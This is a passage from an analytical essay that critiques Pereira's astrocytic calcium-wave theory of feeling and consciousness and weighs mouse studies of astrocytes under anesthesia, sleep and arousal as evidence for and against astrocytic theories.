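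5. This wave is her felt response to what she sees, in this case delight.
6. The wave acts back on the neurons, strengthening or weakening their activity, and so affects what she does and remembers.

Pereira and Furlan (2010), in *Astrocytes and human cognition*, call a single astrocyte a "Local Hub" and the network a "Master Hub". They use "domino effect" for the spread of calcium from one place to the next, and "carousel effect" for the mutual activation of neurons and astrocytes in many places at once.

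Pereira, Pereira and Furlan (2011), in *Recent Advances in Brain Physiology and Cognitive Processing*, state that neurons process information and astrocytes generate an emotional response to it. Pereira, Santos and Barros (2013), in *The Calcium Wave Model of the Perception-Action Cycle*, also claim that processing without feeling is unconscious. In their scheme, a brain can recognize a pattern, work out its meaning and act on it unconsciously. The process becomes conscious only if the meaning triggers a large calcium wave. Step 5 therefore makes astrocytes constituents of experience, and step 6 also makes them modulators.

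### How the theory changed

To explain binding, Pereira and Furlan (2009) proposed that calcium waves unite scattered patterns into one conscious episode. In *Analog modeling of human cognitive functions with tripartite synapses*, Pereira (2010) described astrocytes as analog computers whose hardware is calcium waves that spread via ATP.

In 2011, Pereira and colleagues connected the model to psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In that theory, many unconscious processes run in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Pereira and colleagues suggested that the astrocyte network could be this workspace.

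In *The Dynamical Signature of Conscious Processing*, Pereira, Foz and Rocha (2017) give astrocytes a smaller role than in the 2011 version. They accept that neurons can broadcast contents within about 100 milliseconds, but hold that a content must also enter a slow wave to become part of a complex conscious episode. This is more plausible than the earlier version, because astrocytes are too slow to broadcast anything across the brain in that time. But it means that neurons do the broadcasting, which is what defines a workspace. Astrocytes add feeling and integration over longer periods, and global workspace theory gives no reason to assign either to them.

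Pereira's account of the wave also changed. In the 2011 version, glutamate from neurons raises IP3 in astrocytes, which releases calcium from their internal store. The paper compared this calcium to the ions in a kind of quantum computer that traps charged atoms and computes with their vibrations. Critics pointed out that the calcium ions in such a computer have lost one electron, whereas those in the body have lost two. Other researchers found that mice with a disrupted IP3 pathway had no serious trouble with cognitive tasks. Fernandes de Lima and Pereira (2016) conceded in *The Plastic Glial-Synaptic Dynamics within the Neuropil* that such results put the original interpretation in question.

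Pereira's answer to both problems is the "hydro-ionic wave", in which several kinds of positive ion repel one another and pass energy through the watery gel of the tissue. But in *Epistemological implications of astroglia scientific research*, Pereira (2025) again describes IP3 releasing calcium from the store and doesn't explain why the mice managed so well. If feeling needs large IP3-dependent calcium rises and guides memory and action, mice without those rises should behave very differently from normal mice.

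The 2025 version also links feeling to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps the body and brain stable. A stimulus disturbs the brain's balance, and the astrocytes' reaction evaluates the disturbance. The wave's changing amplitude gives the content its *valence*, or how good or bad it feels. Pereira now describes sentience, the capacity to feel, as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

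### Can the fields move the ions?

In the 2025 paper, synchronized fields move ions, and this shapes the calcium wave. A rough calculation shows how weak the effect on one ion would be. Suppose that the field is 5 millivolts per millimeter, which is strong for normally active cortex, and that an astrocyte is 50 micrometers wide. The voltage difference across the cell is then 0.25 millivolts. A calcium ion carries two units of charge, and the energy of random thermal motion at body temperature corresponds to about 27 millivolts per unit of charge. The energy that the field gives an ion crossing the whole cell, as a fraction of its thermal energy, is therefore

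(2 × 0.25) / 27 ≈ 0.02

The field contributes about 2 percent as much energy as random motion does, and it reverses direction several times a second or more. The cell membrane also shields the inside of the astrocyte from most of the field.

A weak field can have noticeable effects if a cell amplifies it. Neurons close to firing can amplify it because they have many channels that open in response to voltage. Astrocytes have some voltage-gated calcium channels too, but *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* cites experiments in which blocking several types left spontaneous calcium signals in the fine processes unchanged. These channels seem to matter mainly when something strongly shifts the astrocyte's voltage, such as a large rise in potassium outside the cell.

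Silva (2019) triggered spreading calcium waves in cultured astrocytes by applying 600 or 800 millivolts through electrodes. Local field potentials in the brain rarely exceed a few millivolts. The two figures are not directly comparable because the cells did not experience the full electrode voltage, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the brain's own fields would be strong enough to trigger such waves.

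Pereira's proposal doesn't depend on the fields, however, because synchronized neurons can affect astrocytes chemically. If many synapses release glutamate onto one astrocyte together, they are more likely to raise its calcium above the threshold. The simulation by Polykretis and colleagues showed a similar effect. *Astrocyte as Spatiotemporal Integrating Detector of Neuronal Activity* (Gordleeva, Ermolaeva and colleagues, 2019) also modeled how an astrocyte might combine signals from its processes and coordinate the neurons around it.

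The chemical version has its own difficulty, because adult astrocytes respond less to glutamate than researchers once thought. According to *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*, mGluR5, the receptor most closely linked to IP3 and calcium release, declines sharply after the first three weeks of life in rodents. Two related receptors, mGluR2 and mGluR3, persist and respond to bursts of activity. In one hippocampal pathway, about half of the calcium responses that researchers evoked electrically depended on these two receptors. So synchronized neurons can probably shape astrocytic calcium, at least locally, without relying on electric fields.

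### Is there a large-scale wave?

No one has recorded a wave that combines patterns from distant areas in an awake brain, as step 4 requires. The 2013 paper cites a study that found large-scale calcium waves in living mice, and Atlas of Science's *Astroglial magnetic fields and cortical neuronal coupling* gives a speed of 61 micrometers per second for waves of this kind. At that speed, a wave could not link distant areas in the two seconds Pereira allows for an episode.

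In 2017, Pereira and colleagues described the wave as a standing wave, which stays in place instead of traveling. This doesn't avoid the problem of speed. A standing wave, like the vibration of a guitar string, forms when waves moving in opposite directions overlap. Its wavelength is the speed of those waves multiplied by the time one cycle takes:

wavelength = speed × period

A wave that travels at 61 micrometers per second with a period of two seconds has a wavelength of 122 micrometers. Calcium would be rising at one point while it fell at another half a wavelength, or 61 micrometers, away. The wave would therefore alternate from roughly one cell to the next, and could not form a single pattern across the visual and auditory cortex.

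Calcium waves are also unlikely to add up as Pereira suggests. He proposes that small waves build a global one by constructive interference, as two ripples on a pond briefly make a higher one when they meet. But colliding calcium waves tend to cancel out, because each runs into a region where the other has just shut the store's channels. Small rises in calcium that have not yet become waves can combine, as they did inside the simulated astrocyte of Polykretis and colleagues, but only over short distances.

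Pereira can reply that his wave consists of vibrating ions, not of changes in calcium concentration, but then the images he relies on are not evidence for it. The light in those images comes from the calcium indicator, so they show changes in concentration. Pereira writes instead that the ions emit photons as their energy changes, and that some of these photons reach the microscope. Repulsion between positive ions also could not carry a wave far by itself, because in the salty fluid of the brain, negative ions gather around each positive one and cancel its electrical influence within about a nanometer.

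The closest observed match to step 4 is the widespread rise in calcium that occurs when norepinephrine reaches many astrocytes at once. Such rises may also affect neurons, as step 6 requires. Purushotham and Buskila cite an experiment in living animals in which astrocytic calcium helped switch the cortex into a slow rhythm by regulating glutamate outside the cells. Pereira could identify a feeling with the pattern of simultaneous rises instead of a single wave. But norepinephrine from the brainstem coordinates that pattern, so the astrocytes would no longer be combining information from distant areas, which was the original reason for including them in the proposal.

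### Two seconds for one episode

Pereira, Foz and Rocha distinguish simple conscious contents, which neurons produce quickly, from complex episodes. In their example, a person sees a small white ball drop into a hole within a few hundred milliseconds, but takes longer to grasp that this is a golf tournament and that the player may now win. They estimate that a complex episode takes about two seconds, one for the calcium wave to form and one for it to act back on the neurons.

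Their evidence for this figure is indirect. They cite psychological experiments that suggest a "conscious present" of two or three seconds. Members of the team had also recorded scalp voltages from 40 people who were answering questions, and found similar waveforms in two successive one-second periods. They add that functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, follows brain activity on a similar timescale. But the timescale of functional MRI depends on how fast blood vessels respond, so it is weak evidence of how long an experience takes. None of these methods timed a calcium signal in an astrocyte, and the existing measurements are not encouraging. In ferrets, whose sharply tuned astrocytes Pereira cites as support, the astrocytes responded several seconds after the neurons.

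Pereira and colleagues also argue by elimination. Excitation in a neuron's dendrites fades within about 150 milliseconds, or 300 if other areas send signals back. They argue that something must keep it going for two seconds, and propose that astrocytes sustain it by releasing glutamate, which causes slow inward currents in neurons. However, neurons that excite one another in a loop can stay active much longer than a single potential. Some neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex keep firing for several seconds while the animal remembers a location. The slow inward currents are also doubtful evidence because a later study found no link between them and astrocyte activity.

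A further argument concerns brain rhythms. A slow cycle can contain many faster ones, so Pereira and colleagues conclude that a slow wave must be what integrates the fast rhythms of neurons. As a speculative illustration, they offer the rule

*Y* = 2*X* + 0.5

Applying the rule repeatedly from 1 cycle per second, with each result as the next *X*, gives 2.5, 5.5, 11.5, 23.5, 47.5 and 95.5. These numbers roughly match the standard frequency bands of the electroencephalogram (EEG), the recording of voltages at the scalp. But the bands are wide and each is about twice as fast as the one before, so almost any rule that doubles the frequency will fit them. The two-second episode corresponds to 0.5 cycles per second, which isn't part of the series, since the rule turns 0.5 into 1.5. Even if slow cycles organize fast ones, neurons also produce slow rhythms, so the slow cycles need not come from astrocytes.

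Experiments on the timing of perception create a more serious problem. In one that Pereira and colleagues review, people saw a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by other characters that could hide it. Whether they saw the digit depended on the delay between the two, and corresponded to activity in a network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas about 270 to 300 milliseconds after the digit appeared. From this and similar studies, the team concludes that visual awareness begins just after 300 milliseconds. By their own estimate, the calcium wave is then less than halfway through forming. Three of Pereira's claims therefore conflict:

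- People become aware of a stimulus soon after 300 milliseconds.
- Processing without feeling is unconscious.
- Feeling requires a large-scale calcium wave, which takes about a second to form.

Pereira could say that a partly formed wave is enough, but he would then have to explain what the rest of the wave adds. He could instead say that the wave left over from the previous moment supplies the feeling, but that wave was a response to something else. The simplest solution is to drop the second claim and say that the wave adds feeling to contents that are already conscious. This fits the golf example well, but it means astrocytes do not make those contents conscious.

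Sudden feelings are hard to explain even on this weaker view. The sharp pain of a pinprick comes well within a second and is unpleasant from the start. If the unpleasantness were a wave that takes a second to form, it should arrive noticeably late.

### Why should this wave be felt?

The claim that processing without feeling is unconscious sounds plausible partly because "feeling" has two meanings. In the broad sense, every experience is a feeling, because there is something it is like to see gray or hear a hum, so unconscious processing lacks feeling by definition. In the narrow sense, a feeling is a pleasant or unpleasant emotional response. It is far from obvious that every experience includes one, since someone can look at a blank wall without liking or disliking it.

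Pereira uses "feeling" in both the broad and the narrow sense. In *O conceito de sentimento no monismo de triplo aspecto*, he calls feeling the mark of consciousness and says that we are conscious when we feel the meaning of information. This claim is most convincing in the broad sense. But he proposes that astrocytes evaluate content as good or bad, which is feeling in the narrow sense. Even strong evidence that astrocytes contribute to pleasure and distress would not show that they contribute to the experience of seeing a gray wall.

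Pereira also has to explain why the astrocytic calcium wave is felt when other waves are not. Calcium waves pass through the liver and the heart, and electrical waves pass through the cortex. He points out that astrocytes sit between the neurons that bring in information and those that control action, and considers them a "perfect candidate" for the capacity to feel what happens. But many neurons also sit between these two groups, including those that connect sensory areas to motor areas.

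Pereira's philosophy, triple-aspect monism, treats the physical, the unconscious mental and the conscious as three aspects of one reality. According to *Triple-aspect monism*, large astrocytic waves "instantiate feelings". This suggests the property reading, on which feeling depends on the physical wave itself. That reading also fits a prediction in the 2017 paper that a digital machine should become conscious of the information it processes if someone adds living tissue with the right waves. But if any such wave in living tissue is enough, feeling may occur in surprising places. *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, which develops Pereira's ideas about sentience, includes plants among the organisms whose waves make feeling possible.

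To exclude calcium waves in the liver, Pereira could require that the wave respond to information, evaluate it and guide behavior. But if this causal role is what matters, anything else that filled it would also qualify, including a network of neurons, and the astrocytic wave would no longer be special.

### Sentences on a screen

The subtitle of the 2013 paper refers to evidence from "semantic relevance in memory experiments". Pereira and colleagues projected sentences for 157 undergraduates. Some sentences concerned matters relevant to the students' lives, such as fellowships or sports, and appeared once. Others were irrelevant and also appeared once. A third set, also irrelevant, described, for example, events in distant small towns and appeared several times. The students then answered one written question about each sentence. They remembered the relevant sentences best, the repeated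 irrelevant ones next best, and the irrelevant ones shown once worst.

The researchers use the calcium wave model to interpret this result. On this account, a relevant sentence sets off a strong positive wave that strengthens neuronal activity and helps the memory form, whereas a boring one sets off a weak or negative wave. But they measured only questionnaire answers, and they acknowledge that other models also fit the results. People tend to pay more attention to what concerns them and can connect it to what they already know, so nearly every theory of memory would predict the same pattern, whether or not astrocytes carry feeling. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the proposal.

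Other findings about memory seem to contradict the model. In the model, a good feeling strengthens neuronal activity and a bad one weakens it, so people should remember unpleasant events poorly. But many people remember an accident or a humiliation for years, and a mouse can learn to fear a place after a few shocks. Pereira would have to separate how bad a feeling is from how intense it is, and let intensity determine what the brain stores.

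### Tests, and results that would count against the theory

Pereira proposes combining images of the changing amplitude of astrocytic calcium with records of behavior and, in patients who are awake during brain surgery, reports of what they feel. The 2017 paper also predicts that different kinds of mental state will correlate with different kinds of wave, that specific EEG patterns will accompany specific kinds of conscious processing, and that doctors could treat emotional disorders by controlling the waves. The EEG prediction fits most theories of consciousness. The prediction about a machine with living tissue is more distinctive, but nobody knows how to check whether such a machine is conscious.

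The surgical test would be the most informative, but it is hard to carry out. Besides opening the skull, researchers would need a safe way to put a calcium indicator into the patient's astrocytes. They would then have to separate valence from arousal. A frightening picture and a delightful one can both trigger norepinephrine release and raise calcium in many astrocytes, so a link between calcium and strong emotion would be little evidence for Pereira's theory. The theory predicts that the pattern of calcium differs between pleasant and unpleasant experiences even when they are equally arousing.

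Pereira doesn't say which results would refute his theory, but his premises suggest some. The theory would be weakened if patients reported clear feelings before any large-scale calcium pattern had formed, or if equally arousing pleasures and pains produced the same pattern. An experiment that disrupted the pattern but left patients' reported feelings, choices and memories unchanged would be stronger evidence against it. Pereira could not reply that the feeling had vanished without affecting what the patients said, because he holds that the wave acts back on neurons.

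A positive result would be harder to interpret. If disrupting the pattern dulled a patient's feelings, that could mean either that astrocytes carry the feeling or that they only modulate neurons that do.

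## Evidence from anesthesia, sleep and arousal

Anesthesia and sleep reversibly interrupt waking consciousness, so researchers use them to find out what else in the brain changes when consciousness does. Most of this work concerns neurons, but several groups have also imaged astrocytes in mice as the animals went under anesthesia, slept or woke up. A few have activated astrocytes to see whether the mice then woke sooner or later.

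### Astrocytes under three anesthetics

Thrane, Thrane and colleagues (2012), in *General anesthesia selectively disrupts astrocyte calcium signaling in the awake mouse cortex*, compared calcium signals in the neocortical astrocytes of awake and anesthetized mice. They filmed the signals under a microscope while the mice were awake with their heads held still. They then gave the mice one of three anesthetics for 30 minutes: inhaled isoflurane (1 to 1.5 percent), urethane (1.25 grams per kilogram of body weight), or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine (120 and 10 milligrams per kilogram).

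These drugs work in different ways. Isoflurane strengthens inhibition by GABA, among other effects, while ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors. Yet all three treatments markedly suppressed calcium rises in the cell bodies and processes of astrocytes. They reduced spontaneous signals as well as responses to whisker stimulation and to a chemical applied to activate astrocytic receptors. The anesthetics also masked the widespread, synchronized rises that seemed to accompany arousal in awake mice.

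The signals depended on IP3R2, so the result mainly concerns large rises in calcium. The team's dye also shows little of what happens in the finest processes, where anesthesia may affect the fast local signals differently.

Some lower doses of anesthetic did not change how neurons responded to whisker stimulation but still suppressed the astrocytic signals. Thrane and colleagues concluded that anesthetics may act on astrocytes independently of neuronal activity, and proposed that this contributes to sedation.

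Isoflurane does not suppress calcium signals in all glia. *Microglial calcium signaling is attuned to neuronal activity in awake mice* reports that 1.5 to 2 percent isoflurane increased calcium activity in microglial processes, by 290 percent at its peak. The same dose reduced calcium signals in excitatory neurons by 91 percent. The low-dose result is especially important because at surgical doses like this one, the effects of losing astrocytic signals are impossible to separate from the effects of losing neuronal ones.

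### From fewer signals to lost consciousness

Someone who thinks that astrocytes are constituents of experience might use these findings as follows:

1. General anesthetics abolish consciousness.
2. At some doses, they suppress astrocytic calcium signals but leave neurons working normally.
3. Therefore, anesthetics abolish consciousness by suppressing astrocytic signals.
4. Therefore, those signals are part of what consciousness consists in.

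Thrane and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The last step fails even if the earlier steps hold, because losing an enabling condition also abolishes consciousness. The earlier steps have problems too.

The first two premises may not apply to the same dose. An anesthetic dose too low to change how neurons respond to whisker stimulation may also be too low to make a mouse unconscious. If the mouse was only drowsy, it was still having experiences while its astrocytic signals declined, which would count against the view that experience consists of those signals.

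A normal response to whisker stimulation is also weak evidence that neurons are working normally. According to the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026), anesthetics typically disrupt communication between brain regions more than they silence any one region. In human volunteers, propofol, a common injected anesthetic, weakened connections among frontal areas, parietal areas and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals to the cortex. It largely spared the networks for basic hearing and vision. In rats given high concentrations of isoflurane, whisker signals still reached the thalamus, but the thalamus responded only briefly at the start instead of sustaining its response.

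Anesthesia can also disrupt signaling within a neuron. The large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex receive some of their input at the tips of long dendrites, far from the cell body. Kordas describes an experiment in which activating these tips made the neurons fire strongly in awake mice but not in anesthetized ones. Recordings of the neurons' responses to whisker stimulation might not show this change if the whisker signals arrive closer to the cell body.

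*General Anesthetic Conditions Induce Network Synchrony and Disrupt Sensory Processing* reports that a high dose of isoflurane made nearby neurons fire in synchrony in the part of the cortex that receives whisker signals, and disrupted the separate zones there that process different sensory signals. Ketamine and urethane also produced synchrony. *Subtype-specific modulation of inhibitory interneurons by general anesthetics* reports that isoflurane, propofol and ketamine all suppress excitatory neurons in the mouse cortex. These results show that ruling out changes in neurons at the lowest doses Thrane and colleagues used would require measuring much more than a sensory response, though they don't prove that such changes occurred.

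A drop in norepinephrine would be a simpler explanation for the loss of astrocytic signals. Anesthetics generally quiet the locus coeruleus, and removing most of the norepinephrine from the cortex of awake mice prevents nearly all detectable calcium signals in astrocytes. If low doses reduced the norepinephrine reaching the astrocytes, then the anesthetic still acted through neurons in the brainstem, whose activity a recording from the whisker cortex would not detect.

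The response to a directly applied chemical may be weaker because anesthetics act on the astrocytes themselves, but a shortage of norepinephrine could also explain it. Experiments in mice and fruit flies have found that norepinephrine makes astrocytes more sensitive to other signals. Supplying norepinephrine to a small patch of cortex under a low dose of anesthetic could test this explanation. If the calcium signals returned, a shortage of norepinephrine would probably have caused their loss.

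### Ketamine and vivid experience

Ketamine can make people unresponsive without ending their experience. Kordas describes a study in which volunteers received enough of it to stop responding and later reported vivid experiences. Volunteers who had become similarly unresponsive on propofol or xenon did not. Under ketamine, the cortex also kept responding to stimulation in a complex way. Together with the results in mice, this suggests an argument against the astrocytic theories:

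1. Ketamine suppresses astrocytic calcium signals.
2. People can have vivid experiences under ketamine.
3. Therefore, vivid experience does not require those signals.

If the argument worked, it would rule out large calcium rises both as an essential part of experience and as an enabling condition for it. Its weakest point is the first premise, because Thrane and colleagues gave ketamine together with xylazine. Xylazine is a veterinary sedative that activates α2 receptors on locus coeruleus neurons, which reduces norepinephrine release. Xylazine alone might therefore have suppressed the calcium signals.

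Ketamine alone can have the opposite effect. Duque (2024) reports that an injection of 20 milligrams per kilogram raised calcium in astrocytes of the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, in six awake mice. This was a sixth of the ketamine dose in the mixture, and too little to anesthetize a mouse. Ketamine may raise astrocytic calcium at low doses and suppress it at high ones, or it may suppress it only in combination with xylazine. Mice also break down drugs faster than people do, so the same dose per kilogram has different effects in the two species, which makes comparison harder.

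Ketamine may preserve experience because of its effects on neurons. This explanation is as good as the one a supporter of the astrocytic theories might give, that the drug keeps astrocytes active. Kordas writes that ketamine lowered the overall activity of cortical neurons in mice but increased it in a subset of excitatory ones. He adds that deeper ketamine anesthesia produces slower and less complex brain activity, so people may not have vivid experiences at every dose.

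Researchers have yet to film astrocytes in mice given only ketamine, at a dose that makes the mice unresponsive while their cortex still responds in a complex way. If the calcium signals disappeared in that state, the argument against the theories would be much stronger, but it would still rest on what people report afterward. A volunteer who describes a vivid scene may not be able to tell whether she experienced it while unresponsive or while waking up, although the complex cortical responses suggest that some of these experiences occurred before waking began.

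### What the righting reflex measures

Mice can't describe their experiences, so experimenters usually judge anesthesia by the righting reflex, which normally makes a mouse placed on its back turn over at once. Researchers treat the loss of this reflex as the counterpart of a patient losing consciousness, and its return as the counterpart of waking up. They also measure the EC50, the anesthetic concentration at which half of the animals have lost or regained the reflex.

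The righting reflex is a useful measure of how strongly an anesthetic affects an animal, because it is easy to observe and changes predictably with the dose. But turning over also requires a sense of balance, working muscles and circuits in the brainstem. A drug that paralyzed the muscles would abolish the reflex in a fully conscious mouse. Animals can also right themselves after surgical removal of the cortex. If experience depends on the cortex, the return of the reflex does not guarantee that experience has returned.

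Kordas distinguishes several abilities that usually disappear together under anesthesia but can be lost separately: responding to events, being aware of one's surroundings, having experiences, and remembering them later. A dreamer has experiences but is mostly unaware of her surroundings. A patient could be aware of an operation and remember nothing, because drugs can impair memory through receptors in the hippocampus that don't cause their sedative effect. The righting reflex directly tests only the ability to respond.

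Recordings of brain activity can't yet reliably separate a loss of experience from a loss of awareness of one's surroundings. In studies that repeatedly woke people from sleep or sedation and asked what they had experienced, EEG patterns that researchers had taken as signs of unconsciousness often also varied with whether people were aware of their surroundings, and none tracked the presence of experience alone. In a study of 160 healthy men, metabolism in the thalamus under three anesthetics distinguished those who were aware of their surroundings from those who weren't, but under a form of ketamine it did not.

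If activating astrocytes makes a mouse turn over sooner, astrocytes can affect its arousal. Inferring that the mouse also regains experience sooner is reasonable when it is waking from isoflurane, but much less secure with ketamine.

### Activating astrocytes in anesthetized mice

Researchers can activate astrocytes in one brain region by making them express an engineered receptor, hM3Dq, and then administering clozapine N-oxide (CNO), a drug that otherwise has little effect. CNO activates the receptor, which sets off reactions that release calcium from the cells' internal store.

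*Activation of astrocytes in the basal forebrain in mice* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used this method in the basal forebrain, a region low in the front of the brain that helps control sleep and waking. The receptor reached 88 percent of the astrocytes there, and 95 percent of the cells that carried it were astrocytes. *Parabrachial nucleus astrocytes regulate wakefulness and isoflurane anesthesia in mice* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the same method in the parabrachial nucleus, a group of neurons in the brainstem that promotes waking. Both teams gave mice 1.4 percent isoflurane and measured how long they took to lose the righting reflex and how long they took to recover it after the gas stopped.

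| Treatment of astrocytes | Time to lose the reflex, with and without treatment | Time to recover it, with and without treatment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the basal forebrain | 132 and 151 seconds | 498 and 331 seconds | Lin and colleagues |
| Toxin in the basal forebrain | 155 and 137 seconds | 314 and 367 seconds | Lin and colleagues |
| Activation in the parabrachial nucleus | No significant change | 112 and 182 seconds | Liu and colleagues |

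Activating astrocytes in the basal forebrain made mice go under anesthesia faster and wake more slowly. The table compares these mice with mice that received CNO but lacked the receptor, so side effects of CNO cannot explain the difference. The EEG also suggested deeper anesthesia, with more slow delta activity and less fast beta activity, although Lin and colleagues compared only four mice in each group. Activating the astrocytes did not change the EEG before the mice received isoflurane.

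The toxin, L-α-aminoadipic acid, impairs astrocytes and had the opposite effect. This supports the conclusion that astrocytes were responsible, but the toxin also disrupts their housekeeping functions. The paper may have mislabeled standard deviations as standard errors. With eight mice per group, the differences it reports as statistically significant would not be significant if the values were standard errors, but would be if they were standard deviations.

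Activating parabrachial astrocytes with the drug CNO, which acts on a receptor engineered into the cells, made mice harder to anesthetize. The isoflurane concentration at which half of them lost the righting reflex rose from 0.68 to 0.80 percent. When the researchers lowered the concentration, half of the mice recovered the reflex at 0.68 percent instead of 0.54. In mice without the receptor, CNO did not significantly change either value or the time they took to wake.

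Activating the same astrocytes also kept unanesthetized mice awake. Over four daytime hours, when mice mostly sleep, they were awake for 200 minutes after CNO and 97 minutes after a dummy injection. REM sleep fell from 15 minutes to less than one. The mice received CNO the day after the dummy injection, so the order might have affected the result, but CNO did not alter sleep in mice without the receptor.

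Liu and colleagues also tried to inhibit the astrocytes with another engineered receptor, hM4Di. Over three hours, time awake fell from 76 to 60 minutes, and the EEG showed deeper anesthesia under isoflurane. However, Lin and colleagues point out that hM4Di silences neurons but not astrocytes. In astrocytes, it releases calcium from the store, much as hM3Dq does. If it did so here, both receptors raised calcium in the same astrocytes but had opposite effects on wakefulness, so the effect must depend on something other than the amount of calcium, such as its timing or the other reactions that each receptor starts.

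The gene Ndufs4 encodes part of the machinery that mitochondria use to supply a cell with energy. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which mice lacking this gene only in their astrocytes were far more sensitive to inhaled anesthetics, and they take this to show that waking normally from anesthesia requires healthy astrocytes. The most straightforward interpretation is that the astrocytes provided an enabling condition, since a cell short of energy would clear glutamate and potassium less effectively.

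### Why the region matters

Activating astrocytes in the basal forebrain deepened anesthesia, whereas activating them in the parabrachial nucleus lightened it. This is what one would expect if astrocytes modulate the neurons next to them, because the neurons in these regions have different functions and receptors. The results do not fit the hypothesis that consciousness depends on one process throughout the astrocyte network, strengthened by more calcium signaling anywhere in it. Under that hypothesis, activating astrocytes should lighten anesthesia in any region.

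Activating parabrachial astrocytes sped up waking from anesthesia without changing the time to go under, and these results closely resemble those of stimulating neurons there. According to *Involvement of the parabrachial nucleus in emergence from general anesthesia*, electrical stimulation of the nucleus restored the righting reflex in mice still breathing isoflurane, but stimulation of a nearby region did not. In other experiments, activating the connections from the nucleus to the basal forebrain or the lateral hypothalamus helped mice wake from isoflurane without changing how quickly they went under. The simplest explanation is that the astrocytes excited parabrachial neurons, directly or indirectly.

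The paraventricular thalamus, a small part of the thalamus that helps keep animals awake, is another place to test whether astrocytes affect waking. *Recent advances in neural mechanism of general anesthesia induced unconsciousness* reports that activating glutamate-releasing neurons there promotes waking from isoflurane. *Modulatory mechanism of the paraventricular thalamus (PVT) under general anesthesia* traces the connections involved, including one from the locus coeruleus that affects waking from isoflurane but not the initial loss of consciousness. If astrocytes in this region excite the neurons that promote waking, activating the astrocytes should speed waking too.

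The basal forebrain is more complicated because it contains some neurons that promote waking and others that promote sleep. Lin and colleagues suggest that the activated astrocytes released ATP, which became adenosine and weakened excitatory signals to the neurons that promote waking. They did not test this by blocking adenosine, but it would fit the finding that caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, speeds waking from anesthesia. They also note that astrocytes have no long fibers like axons, so the astrocytes probably affected the cortical EEG through neurons.

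A region's role in sleep or waking does not by itself predict what its astrocytes will do. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating astrocytes increased sleep both in the ventrolateral preoptic area, which promotes sleep, and in the lateral hypothalamus, which is involved in waking. In the preoptic area, adenosine from astrocytes excites the neurons that promote sleep. In the lateral hypothalamus, the astrocytes may have inhibited neurons that promote waking.

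Robertson could reply that experience occurs only in the astrocytes of the neocortex, and that astrocytes elsewhere merely regulate arousal. The experiments don't refute this, because none of them activated cortical astrocytes. But if so, they don't support his theory either, because they concern how astrocytes outside the neocortex regulate arousal. They also fit well with the ordinary view that experience depends on neurons.

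### Sleep and dreaming

Studying natural sleep avoids the side effects of drugs. In *A role for astroglial calcium in mammalian sleep and sleep regulation*, Ingiosi, Hayworth and colleagues (2020) fitted six mice with miniature microscopes and filmed astrocytes in the frontal cortex while the animals moved around, slept and woke. They also filmed single astrocytes in four mice with a more precise microscope that required the head to stay still.

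Calcium signals in astrocytes were both more frequent and larger in waking than in non-REM sleep, and lowest on both measures in REM sleep. They were about twice as large in waking as in REM sleep. Activity in different astrocytes was also most synchronized in waking and least in REM sleep. Calcium changed sharply at the transition from REM sleep to waking.

These results only partly support a link between astrocytic calcium and consciousness. Both decline when an animal falls asleep, but REM sleep does not fit this pattern. People woken from REM sleep usually report dreams, often vivid and emotional ones, whereas people woken from deep non-REM sleep more often report nothing. If the same is true of mice, the stage of sleep with the most experience has the weakest astrocytic signals.

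Norepinephrine explains the order better. Locus coeruleus neurons are most active in waking, less active in non-REM sleep and almost silent in REM sleep, so astrocytic calcium follows the supply of norepinephrine. This is a serious problem for Pereira's theory in particular, because if strong feelings require a large calcium wave across the cortex, they should be unlikely in REM sleep, when most nightmares occur.

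Supporters of the theory could reply that nobody knows whether mice dream, and that the signals were weak but not absent. In REM sleep, the signals in the astrocytes' processes exceeded those in the cell bodies by almost as much as in waking. These local signals may be enough for experience, but then the large, synchronized rises, which were the most promising candidates for a brain-wide astrocytic process, would be unnecessary.

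Changes within non-REM sleep support the same conclusion, because astrocytic calcium is higher in deeper sleep, when people are less likely to report experiences. Sleep is deepest, and EEG slow-wave activity greatest, at the start of an animal's rest period, when it most needs sleep. Ingiosi and colleagues found that astrocytic calcium in non-REM sleep was also highest then and fell as the need for sleep declined. Just after they kept mice awake for six hours, average calcium across waking and sleep was 188 percent of its usual level, and six hours later it was almost back to normal. The increase was most consistent in non-REM sleep.

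Calcium in astrocytes may also help control how animals recover lost sleep. Ingiosi and colleagues reduced it in mice by interfering with STIM1, a protein that helps cells refill their internal calcium stores, and the mice did not compensate normally for lost sleep. Sleep loss also made astrocytes less synchronized during non-REM sleep, even though it makes neurons more synchronized, so astrocyte activity does not simply follow that of the surrounding neurons.

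Other researchers have also found that astrocytic calcium falls during natural sleep, and have studied mice without IP3R2. Lin and colleagues cite this work as showing that disabling an astrocytic calcium pathway impairs slow-wave sleep. The astrocytes of these mice lack nearly all whole-cell calcium rises, yet the mice still wake up and move around. If such rises distinguished conscious brains from unconscious ones, we would expect the mice to have far more trouble with waking than with sleep.

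### When astrocytic signals calm the cortex

In deep sleep and under many anesthetics, neurons in the cortex alternate between firing together and falling silent, about once a second or less often. This rhythm, called the slow oscillation, is closely related to loss of responsiveness. Kordas describes recordings from inside the human brain in which people given propofol stopped responding soon after a rhythm of this kind appeared.

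Astrocytes can help start the slow oscillation. In *Astrocytes regulate cortical state switching in vivo*, Poskanzer and Yuste (2016) imaged astrocytic calcium in the cortex of mice anesthetized with urethane while recording neuronal activity. Calcium rose in the astrocytes before the cortex switched into the slow oscillation. When they used light to activate astrocytes, the cortex made the same switch. The astrocytes seemed to cause the switch by regulating extracellular glutamate.

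So more astrocytic signaling led to a less aroused cortex, whereas the disappearance of these signals under anesthesia might suggest the opposite. But the switch was between two states of an already anesthetized brain, so we can't assume that activating the same astrocytes in an alert mouse would make it unconscious.

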